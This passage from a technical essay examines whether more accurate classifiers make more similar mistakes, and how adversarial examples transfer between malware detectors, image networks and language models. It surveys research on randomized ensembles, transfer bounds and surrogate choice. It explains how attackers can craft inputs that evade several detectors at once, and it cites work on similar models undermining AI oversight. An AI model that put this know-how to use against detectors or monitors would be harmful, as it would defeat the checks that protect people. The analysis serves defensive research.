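Accuracy can now affect the result in two ways, which may oppose each other. Suppose better training makes two detectors more alike, raising t from 50% to 80%, but also makes each harder to beat, lowering a from 90% to 60%. The error after attack then drops from 67.5% to 54%, so the company is better off even though the detectors fail together more often.

If one detector is much harder to beat than the other, switching between them at equal odds can do harm, which is impossible in the 2014 model. Sengupta and colleagues retrained their three networks on altered images, a common defence called adversarial training, and then tried a stronger attack. The most accurate network misread 20% of the attacked images when used alone. Switching among all three at equal odds would raise that to about 23%, because another of the networks misread 40%. They tested that attack on only 20 images,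 so the difference is less than one image, but the reason for it is general.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles* reports results for pairs of networks of three sizes, all trained to resist attack and tested on small colour photographs. For a pair, a(1 + t)/2 corresponds to the measured error under attack if both networks are vulnerable on the same images.

| Network | Ordinary error, pair | Error after attack, single network | Error after attack, switching pair |
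|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (smallest) | 25.4% | 58.0% | 55.6% |
| MobileNetV1 | 20.4% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18 (largest) | 17.3% | 51.3% | 49.5% |

The more accurate pairs did better under attack. If the two members of each pair were equally easy to beat, these figures imply that t was about 92% for the smallest networks and 93% for the largest, while a fell from 58% to 51%. Switching gained only about two percentage points in each case, as expected with t so high.

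The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the error after attack includes images that the networks misclassify even without an attack. The attack removed 40.5% of the smallest pair's ordinary accuracy and 38.9% of the largest pair's, so most of the gain came from having fewer ordinary mistakes. A malware author usually starts with a file that the detector would catch, so the nearly constant figure of about 40% is more relevant to that kind of attacker. Three networks tested on one set of images are also too few to establish a trend.

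Estimates of a and t are also only as reliable as the attack used to obtain them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack method consistent if, for every input that all the classifiers get right, it finds a permitted change that lowers their average accuracy whenever one exists. An inconsistent method misses some of these changes and makes switching look safer than it is. This happened with a well-known randomised defence from 2020, which two groups independently broke after its designers had claimed that odds of nine to one were optimal.

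### One file that beats both detectors

Switching is useless against a file that beats both detectors, the case that Vorobeychik and Li set aside. Let c be the attacker's chance of finding one. Looking for such a file is better than aiming at a single detector when

c > a(1 + t)/2.

With a = 1 and t = 40%, the attacker should try to beat both classifiers if it expects to succeed more than 70% of the time.

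If the attacker can only search through ordinary files, more accurate detectors make a shared mistake harder to find. The attacker must check 1/b files on average to find one, which is 50 files in the running example. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, the average is 100 files when each detector errs on 10% of files and 10,000 when each errs on 1%. Because b can't exceed either detector's error rate, an attacker facing two detectors that each err on 1% of files must check at least 100 files on average, however alike the detectors are. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can build files. For example, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) designs alterations against a whole set of classifiers at once.

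When an attacker aims at a single detector, similarity matters less than the 2014 paper suggests. The factor (1 + t)/2 lies between one half and one, so making two detectors identical can at most double the attacker's success. If better training more than halves a, the company is safer whatever happens to t. With a smaller reduction in a, the result also depends on t. If t rises from 50% to 80%, for example, a must fall by at least a sixth to offset it. If a stays at 1, as Vorobeychik and Li assume, the attacker's success depends only on t. In this model of targeted attacks, better accuracy hurts a company that switches between detectors at equal odds only if a(1 + t) rises as ε falls.

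## Do more accurate models make more similar errors?

Greater accuracy can help an attacker if better training removes the mistakes unique to each of two detectors and leaves the ones they share. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. All of this evidence concerns ordinary errors on questions that nobody altered to fool a model, so these studies don't measure how often an attack that fools one model would also fool another.

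### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models choose between two labels, each is right on 90% of inputs, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of inputs and both give the same wrong label on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each model is instead right on 99% of inputs, they agree on 98.02%. Agreement rises by about 16 percentage points even though their mistakes are still independent.

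Chance-adjusted agreement corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that independent mistakes would produce, which is the "chance" agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means the models agree exactly as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models are 90% accurate and agree on 91% of inputs, and after further training they are 99% accurate and agree on 98.5%.

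| Error rate of each model | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | Chance-adjusted agreement (κ) | Share of one model's mistakes that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 91% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 1% | 98.02% | 98.5% | 0.24 | 25% |

The models agree more often after training, but their mistakes are much less similar. By Vorobeychik and Li's formula, a targeted attack on a company that switches between them with equal probability would now succeed 99.25% of the time, up from 95.5%. An attacker who picks from one model's ordinary mistakes would succeed 62.5% of the time, down from 77.5%. Vorobeychik and Li's evidence from spam filters concerned only agreement, so it is compatible with mistakes becoming either more or less similar.

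The last column of the table gives b/ε, the transfer rate t for that second attacker. When two models have the same error rate ε and there are two labels, κ = (t − ε)/(1 − ε), so κ and this t are nearly equal for accurate models. In the example of 1,000 files, detectors A and B have a t of 40% and a κ of 0.37.

### Language models on multiple-choice questions

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure above to language models. Geirhos and colleagues introduced that measure in 2020 as "error consistency" to compare image classifiers with people. On multiple-choice questions, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models are. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their answers differ even though their probabilities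 are almost identical.

Goel and colleagues therefore calculate how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its probabilities. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two imaginary models, each of which gives the right option the same average probability as its real counterpart and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. Both numbers go into the formula for κ.

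They applied the measure to 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download. The questions came from two test sets: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. On both test sets, they found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and similarity, and the pattern also held within individual question categories.

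Because this measure uses probabilities, it depends partly on how confident the models are. Two identical models score 0 if they always spread their probability evenly over ten options, but 1 if they are always certain. Growing confidence could therefore explain some of the trend, though it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures.

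*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses only each model's chosen answer to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

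They then used a regression to estimate how these rates vary with the two models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where they lacked consistent information on architecture, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 14 points higher on Helm.

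Shared developers and architectures explain only part of the similarity. For two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures, the regression still gives an agreement rate of about 40% on Hugging Face, more than three times the random rate. Some supposedly unrelated models may also have a common origin. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

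Kim and colleagues warn that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, and that better models may choose those more often. Suppose a question has ten options, and good models can rule out all but the right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two good models that get the question wrong will choose the same answer, while weak models that guess will usually choose different ones. The random rate is therefore too low a benchmark for good models on such a question.

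This main measure also doesn't work for malware detectors, because two detectors that are both wrong about a file always give the same answer. A second measure in Kim and colleagues' appendix comes closer to working. It takes the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong and measures how often both gave the same wrong answer. For two average models from different developers, this was about 24% of those questions on both leaderboards.

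On Helm, the share was about 8 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, it was only about 2 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate or both were one standard deviation *less* accurate. Models of similar accuracy shared more mistakes there, whether they were good or bad. Independent mistakes would overlap less as they became rarer, so if the share stays constant as accuracy rises, similarity beyond chance is rising. But a defender cares about the share itself, which barely depended on accuracy on Hugging Face.

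### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Two papers from 2026 tested models on questions without a list of options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and correct, and the correlation was 0.78.

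These figures are hard to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast is enough to make the errors correlate. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters give numbers that are unrelated to the questions and to each other, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their errors would still correlate at about 0.92. A cleaner test would compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no. The average errors are better evidence of a shared fault, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Three models are too few, however, to tell whether similarity rises with accuracy.

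Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and averaged each model's answers to a question to remove random variation. The resulting errors correlated at 0.83 on average between pairs of models.

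This figure has the same problem as Spiro's, because the true answer enters every model's error. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the part of the error that varies linearly with the logarithm of the true answer, which also removes the effect of subtracting the same true answer from every estimate. The correlation was then between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how they treated extreme values. The models therefore tend to err in the same direction on the same questions.

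It is less clear whether the more accurate models made more similar errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the answers of five models, the combination's error followed its members' average error almost exactly (correlation 0.98) but had almost no relation to how strongly the members' errors correlated (−0.10). Together, these figures leave room for only a weak link between accuracy and error similarity among the 15 models tested. However, none was a frontier model, and all ran with extended reasoning switched off.

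### What could make models share mistakes?

Difficulty alone can produce high chance-adjusted agreement, because the "chance" in the formula assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every input. For two models from the same development process, with θ again the probability of an error on a given input,

κ = Var(θ)/(ε(1 − ε)).

In the earlier example with 100 fairly hard and 20 very hard files, κ is 0.50 even though the two detectors share only their development process. Better training raises κ to 0.90 if it removes only the errors on the fairly hard files, but lowers κ to 0.24 if it halves the error probability on every file. Hard inputs alone could therefore make similarity rise with accuracy.

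Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained the trend by sorting questions according to how many models had answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause. But they measured difficulty across the whole set of models, so questions that mainly the stronger models get wrong might not stand out as difficult.

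Wrong labels in a test set can make models' errors look similar when their real errors are unrelated, and this effect is largest when the models are very accurate. Suppose a test has two possible labels, 1% of its items are mislabeled at random, and two models make independent errors. If each model's true error rate is 10%, the measured κ is only 0.07. If the true error rate is 1%, the measured κ is 0.49, because about half of each model's recorded errors are then correct answers to mislabeled items, and both models usually give those answers.

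Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for faulty labels by flagging questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the answer key by a factor of about 30 or more. They flagged 5.5% of the questions, and in the four flagged cases where they could independently check the true value, the models were right. Leaving out all the flagged questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main cause, although this check would have missed smaller errors in the key. Faulty labels probably explain little of Goel and colleagues' trend either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered only 51% of a large subset of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and a few faulty labels hardly matter among that many real errors. They matter more for malware detectors with error rates of a few percent.

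Shared training data is a plausible cause, since developers train language models on much of the same internet text, but the evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models that had also been trained to follow instructions, and suggested that developers may have used similar instruction data. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper on liability for expert services, cites an audit of 18 models in which Kuai and colleagues also blamed shared training data, along with distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the methods used to align models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, however, errors correlated at 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different families, which suggests that data shared only within a family is not the main cause. Data shared by all the families could still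 explain why both correlations are high.

Using a different architecture may not make a model's errors much less similar to those of other models. Nearly all language models use the transformer architecture, so Goel and colleagues compared a model built on an alternative, Mamba, with transformers of similar accuracy. Before instruction training, the Mamba model, which came from the Falcon family, was more similar to the Falcon transformer than to the transformers from other families. After instruction training, the Falcon transformer was slightly more similar to the transformers from other families than to the Mamba model. Each comparison included only one Mamba model, so this is weak evidence about architecture in general.

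### Conventional classifiers

Smaller models make it easier to vary one thing at a time. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict California house prices, using the same algorithm but leaving a different feature out of each. Every pair's errors were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strong among the four models that lost a relatively unimportant feature, such as the number of households, and kept the most useful ones, location and median income. Two malware detectors could likewise share many mistakes if both rely on the same few informative features, even if their other features differ.

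They also trained different algorithms on the same 2,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, made very similar errors. Two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, also made errors similar to each other's, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other algorithms. Sharing training data was therefore not enough to make all the models err in similar ways. Error correlations were more widespread among several language models that the researchers adapted to classify financial news. They attribute this to the transformer design, but language models also share much of their initial training text, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test the effect of accuracy, which the researchers deliberately left unoptimised to save computing time and get more varied errors.

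Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of image networks across a range of accuracies and found that the two networks in a pair disagreed about as often as each one erred. With two labels, that pattern would give a κ of 0.44 at an error rate of 10% and 0.49 at 1%, so similarity would hardly change as the networks improved. κ can't be calculated exactly this way for image sets with ten or more labels, but these results show little sign of the strong trend that Goel and colleagues found in language models.

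## When does an attack on one model also defeat another?

Most evasion methods alter an input until it crosses one model's decision boundary. The altered input counts towards the transfer rate t if it also crosses a second model's boundary. Whether it does depends on where the second boundary lies and the direction in which the attacker moved the input.

### One change and two boundaries

The geometry is easiest to see with linear detectors, which multiply each feature of a file by a fixed weight, add up the results, and flag the file if the total reaches a threshold. The decision boundary of a linear detector is flat, and its weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary that points toward the flagged files. The shortest way to get a flagged file past the detector is therefore to move it through feature space in the opposite direction.

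Let a malicious file lie at distance dA from detector A's boundary and dB from detector B's, and let φ be the angle between the detectors' weight vectors. If the attacker moves the file a distance s directly against A's weights, the file also moves s cos φ towards B's boundary. The file gets past A once s exceeds dA, and past B once s cos φ exceeds dB.

Suppose the angle φ is 60° and the file lies one unit from each boundary. A move of just over one unit gets the file past A, but because cos 60° is 0.5, it covers only about half the distance to B's boundary, so the attack doesn't transfer. If B's boundary were only 0.4 units away, the same move would cross both. With B's boundary one unit away, the attacker could still get past B by continuing in the same direction, for two units in total. An attacker who knew both detectors could aim midway between the two directions and get past both after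 1/cos(φ/2) units, or about 1.15.

| Angle between the weights | Movement towards B's boundary per unit moved against A | Distance needed to pass both, moving directly against A | Shortest distance that passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 0 | never | 1.41 |

At a right angle, no file built against A alone gets past B, but a file that gets past both is only 1.41 units away. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't rule out such a file.

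Accuracy implies a small angle if we also assume that ordinary files vary equally in every direction, following a bell curve, and that both boundaries run through the centre. The detectors then disagree on a share φ/180° of the files, so the angle is 36° if Δ is 20% and about 11° if Δ is 6%. Suppose an attacker takes files that both detectors flag and pushes each one past A's boundary by 0.4 standard deviations. About 64% of these files also get past B at 36°, and about 98% do at 11°. Vorobeychik and Li's formula, 1 − Δ, gives 80% and 94% instead, but their intuition that less disagreement means more transfer is right in this setting.

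If the attacker stops modifying each file as soon as it gets past A, fewer than half of the files get past B, however small the angle is. Measured transfer rates therefore depend on how far past A's boundary the attacker pushes the files.

Real features don't vary equally in every direction. Suppose every ordinary app either asks for permission to send text messages and contains the code that sends them, or does neither. One detector could rely entirely on the permission and another entirely on the code. They would agree on every ordinary app, and if only malicious apps sent texts, both would be perfectly accurate. Their weights would still be at right angles, and an attacker who hid the permission from the first detector would gain nothing against the second. Accuracy constrains the angle between the weights only in directions in which ordinary files vary, and an attacker may be able to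 change a file in other directions.

### Two accurate classifiers share weak points

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that classifiers must share weak points under certain conditions, whatever their design. They assume that a generator g turns a list z of d random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in z can change the image only by a limited amount. The two classifiers must disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, which holds if each mislabels at most δ/2. The first classifier must not assign any single label to more than a fraction 1/2 − δ of the images.

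Suppose the generator changes the image by at most L times the change in z. The theorem then guarantees that, for a random image, a single change of size r or less will alter both classifiers' labels with probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−r²/(2L²)) − 2δ.

At r = 2L the middle term is about 17%. The guarantee covers 79% of images if each classifier misclassifies at most 1% of them (δ = 2%), and 43% if each misclassifies at most 10%. A change of size 2L can be small compared with a typical image, whose size on the same scale is about √d. With L = 1 and d = 400, the change is a tenth the size of the image.

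The δ in this theorem is an upper bound on the disagreement Δ in the 2014 formula, so the theorem supports Vorobeychik and Li in one respect. The less two classifiers disagree, the larger the minimum share of images for which they have a weak point in common. But the true share may be just as high for two inaccurate classifiers.

The theorem also gives no value for t. It shows that a shared change exists, but an attacker who knows only the first classifier may find a different change that doesn't defeat the second. In the linear example with a right angle, every file has a change that beats both detectors, but the shortest attack on A never works against B.

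The theorem also does not guarantee that the new labels are wrong. It applies even to a classifier that labels every image correctly, altered or not, and such a classifier changes its label only when the alteration really turns an image of one kind into an image of another. Some of the shared changes may therefore be of this kind, as in the earlier example of malware that copies a harmless program's features.

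The condition on label shares excludes most malware detectors. With only two labels, one must account for at least half of the decisions, and the condition then allows no disagreement between the detectors. Fawzi and colleagues note that this condition only simplifies the statement and that a general version follows in the same way, but the formula above does not cover two detectors that sometimes disagree. The smooth generator is also an assumption about images, and a small change to a list of file features may not correspond to any program that runs.

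### Bounds on transfer

Neural networks have curved boundaries. Near a given image, the gradient of a network's loss has the same role as the weights in a linear detector. The loss for a label is large when the network gives that label little probability, and its gradient is the direction of change in the image that raises the loss fastest. The gradient similarity S of two networks is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A network is smooth if its gradient changes slowly from one point to the next, and β is the maximum rate of this change.

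Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, used these quantities to bound the probability that a label-targeted attack transfers. They count a transfer when both networks classify the original image correctly and both give the altered image the label that the attacker chose. Let a be the probability that the attack beats the first network, r the largest change allowed, and ε1 and ε2 the two error rates on ordinary images. The probability of a transfer is at least

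a − (ε1 + ε2) − [r(2 − a) + a·c1]/(c2 + r) − [ra/(c2 + r)]·√(2 − 2S),

where S is the lowest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels, and c1 and c2 depend on the losses, gradients and smoothness of the first and second network. Yang and colleagues treat c2 as small. If it is zero, c1 takes its most favourable value of −r, and the attack always beats the first network, the bound simplifies to

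1 − (ε1 + ε2) − √(2 − 2S).

With S = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum is 15% if each network errs on 20% of images and 53% if each errs on 1%. Reducing either network's error rate raises the minimum, as the 2014 intuition would suggest, and the same reduction has the same effect in either network.

However, this effect comes at least partly from the way transfers are counted. An image counts as a transfer only if both networks got it right before the attack, so more accurate networks have more images that can count. Suppose an attack fools both networks on half of the images that both initially get right. If both get the same 60% of images right, the probability of a transfer is 30%. If both get the same 98% right, the probability rises to 49%, even though the attack is no better at transferring.

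Yang and colleagues also derived a maximum. Write ξ1 and ξ2 for the networks' average losses on ordinary images. The probability of a transfer is at most

(ξ1 + ξ2) / [ℓ − rB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βr²],

where ℓ is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's chosen label on any unaltered input, B is the steepest gradient, and S′ is the highest gradient similarity. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, which requires small changes. A single ordinary image that one network already places close to the chosen label can be enough to make it useless.

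Better performance helps the defender here, because lower losses reduce the maximum. For example, with ℓ = 3, rB = 1, βr² = 0.1 and average losses of 0.1, the maximum is 22% if the gradients can point the same way (S′ = 1) and 17% if they are never closer than a right angle (S′ = 0). Halving both losses reduces the 22% to 11%, a larger drop than the change in similarity produces.

The two bounds point in opposite directions because both concern the chance that the attack beats both networks, which depends on both the success rate a and the transfer rate t. The upper bound holds even when the two networks are identical. In that case t is 1, so the bound must limit how often the attack beats even one network. The upper bound is therefore compatible with t rising, falling or staying the same as networks become more accurate.

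Smoothness tightens both bounds. Without it, low gradient similarity offers little protection, because two winding boundaries can lie close together even when their gradients point in different directions almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore aimed for smooth networks as well as dissimilar gradients when training ensembles whose members were meant not to share weak points.

The minimum is too loose to predict what happens with real networks. Even in its simplified form, it is positive only if S exceeds 0.5, meaning that the gradients are always less than 60° apart. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average gradient similarity of 0.141, or an angle of about 82°, between a ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Yet images built to fool a ResNet18 also fooled a VGG16 71% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps out of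 255, and 91% of the time when it could change by up to 16.

The linear example offers a possible explanation. To fool B at a cosine of 0.141, an attack on A must change the input about seven times as much as a direct attack on B would. But ordinary image networks may be so easy to fool that the permitted change is large enough.

### What predicts transfer?

A surrogate can be more useful to an attacker if it is a little harder to fool. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet50 surrogates that had adversarial training of different strengths. For each surrogate, they altered 1,000 photographs to make it give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested the altered photographs on other networks.

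| Target network | Standard surrogate | Slightly robust surrogate | More robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Each figure is the share of altered images that the target classified with the attacker's chosen label. The success rate against every conventional network in the study peaked at the same slight level of robustness and fell as robustness increased further.

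Springer and colleagues explain why some attacks carry over to other networks by the features that networks rely on. Some patterns in an image help a network identify it but are easy to change without a person noticing. Each standard network relies on its own selection of these fragile patterns. A slightly robust network relies on fragile patterns that overlap with every other network's selection, so attacks on it carry over widely. A very robust network ignores most fragile patterns, so an attack on it doesn't alter those patterns and does less harm to networks that use them.

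Zhang and colleagues examined the same rise and fall in terms of the two quantities in the bounds, smoothness and gradient similarity. As they strengthened the adversarial training, the surrogates quickly became smoother, while their gradients slowly became less similar to the targets'. The gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity only at first.

When an attack transfers to a second network, that network may make the same mistake as the first or a different one. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, separated the two cases on three image sets with ten labels each. They found that most transfers produced the same wrong label, and that the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate. But different mistakes occurred even between networks of the same design trained from the same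 starting weights. With one simple label-targeted attack on one image set, different mistakes made up around 20% of the results. Larger changes to the images made same mistakes more common but did not reduce different ones.

Their explanation also relies on fragile features. An altered picture of a cat may contain traces of both "dog" and "frog", and two networks may weigh these differently and so choose different wrong labels. This can't happen when there are only two labels, as in malware detection. Researchers who count an image attack as transferring only when the wrong labels match will therefore get a lower transfer rate than those who count any error, and only the count of any error corresponds to t.

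Waseda and colleagues also measured the distance from an image to each network's boundary in the direction of the attack. The more similar these distances were for two networks on average, the more often the networks made the same mistake (the correlations were stronger than −0.90). One would expect this from the linear example, although a measure taken along the attack's direction is already close to a measure of transfer.

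The tests used only images that every network classified correctly, so all of the networks agreed about every original image. The 2014 formula would therefore put t at 100% for every pair of networks on those images. But attacks transferred better within a family of designs than between families, a difference that agreement on the original images can't explain.

A more general measure of similarity has had mixed success at predicting transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many image networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks' internal layers respond to a set of images. They report that a model built on these similarities could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some types of attack, but that results varied across subsets of the data. The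 similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45, so the study provides little evidence about pairs of networks that are nearly identical or completely unlike.

### Matching the defender's choice

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference, reports the largest of these experiments, which concerns defences. It tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Of these, 92 were ordinary networks and 89 were "defended", meaning that their developers had tried to make them resist altered images. Eighteen of the networks served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added on average to the targets' error rates.

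| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 19.3 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

On average, an attacker did better with a surrogate of the same type as the target. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, a defended surrogate was about three times as effective as an undefended one, even though the surrogate and target usually had different defences. Earlier benchmarks that used only undefended surrogates therefore made defended models look safer than they were. With the best attack on CIFAR-10, the damage to defended models rose from 4.6 to 17.2 points once the attacker could use a defended surrogate.

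The undefended targets were also more accurate on ordinary images than the defended ones, at 94.0% against 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% against 71.7% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The comparison can't show whether higher accuracy makes attacks transfer, because the two groups also differ in how hard they are to fool at all, and the effect of accuracy can't be separated from that of the defence.

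In the longer 2025 version of their study, Fenaux and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred better to defended targets when the surrogate was harder to fool. They found no clear pattern across ten defended surrogates ranging from least to most robust. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

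*Defense That Attacks* (2025) seems to contradict part of this. It tested four surrogates on eight targets in each group and found that adversarially trained surrogates consistently did more damage. They reduced the targets' average accuracy to about 13%, compared with 33% when both surrogates and targets had standard training. One difference is that the paper allowed changes of 16 steps out of 255, whereas Fenaux and colleagues allowed 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness mattered more, and gradient similarity less, as changes grew larger, which would favour adversarially trained surrogates. The strength of the adversarial training may also differ between the studies, which would matter given the peak that Springer and colleagues found.

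Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The defender picks a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a surrogate of either type, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate under attack. For one strong attack on ImageNet, the payoffs were as follows.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
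| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender keeps its choice of model secret, its best policy is to use an undefended model about 22% of the time, which limits the error rate to 36.07%. If it must announce a fixed choice, it picks the defended model, the attacker matches its attack to that model, and the error rate is 0.34 points higher, at 36.41%. Across the two datasets and nine attacks, secrecy reduced the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points.

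Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, even if the defender reveals only that it has some defence. But the effect is small. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy gave the defender no benefit on CIFAR-10 and a benefit of 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine images in 5,000. A defended model is so much safer that an attacker would usually assume the defender was using one. With the attack in the table, the attacker's best policy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

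Here too, the defender switches between models at random and the payoffs have been measured, and the best odds are far from equal. If the defender used each model half the time, the attacker would use an undefended surrogate and cause an error rate of about 44%. Equal odds do badly because one model is much easier to beat, as with Sengupta and colleagues' retrained networks.

### Does accuracy itself raise transfer?

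A clean test would vary only accuracy and keep the design, data and training method the same, which is difficult because something has to change for accuracy to change. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close. For both CIFAR-10 and a ten-label part of ImageNet, they trained surrogates of a single design on the same images and varied only the training method. They correlated several properties of the surrogates with the success of attacks made using them against eight target networks, at three attack sizes.

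| Property of the surrogate | Correlation with transfer success |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Smoothness | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | −0.26 to 0.29 |
| Rate at which the attack fooled the surrogate | −0.16 to 0.20 |

For all eight targets, the correlation between accuracy and the attack's success was slightly positive for the smallest changes and slightly negative for the largest. Gradient similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Adding accuracy and the rate at which the attack fooled the surrogate raised that figure by at most about five percentage points.

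Training methods that helped surrogates generalise could reduce transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates on blended or patched-together images, a common way to improve performance on new data. The surrogates trained with the strongest versions of these methods had the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy but did worst in transfer attacks. With changes of up to 8 steps, images built against standard surrogates fooled VGG16 71% of the time, compared with 16% for images built against surrogates trained on heavily patched images. These surrogates had learned from a different mix of images, and their gradients were less like the target's.

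These correlations may understate the effect of accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept all the surrogates reasonably accurate. They also varied only the surrogate, whereas Vorobeychik and Li's argument is about two models that improve together.

Waseda and colleagues provide some evidence about less accurate targets. They built attack images against a finished network and tested them on copies saved earlier in its training. The copies had the same design, data and starting weights as the finished network, but early copies are normally less accurate. The attacks transferred especially well, apparently because a network remains similar to its earlier versions. The test used only images that the copies classified correctly, so it can't show how their other mistakes would have affected transfer.

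*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares two kinds of attack on several ResNet18 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. Changes to the images worked about as well on other networks as on the ones they were built against, or slightly less well. Changes to a network's internal representation of the images mostly failed to transfer, though they did best in the first layer, where the networks' representations had probably diverged least. An outsider who can only submit images couldn't make internal changes, so they aren't a realistic attack on a detector. But the experiment shows that accuracy alone doesn't explain transfer, which ranged from high to low among equally accurate networks.

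This evidence suggests that greater accuracy does not raise the transfer rate by itself. The rate rises when the training that improves two models also makes their gradients, or the features they rely on, more similar, and some methods of improving a model make them less similar. None of these experiments improved both models step by step while holding everything else constant, so accuracy could still have a modest direct effect.

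## Is an accurate classifier easier to copy and exploit?

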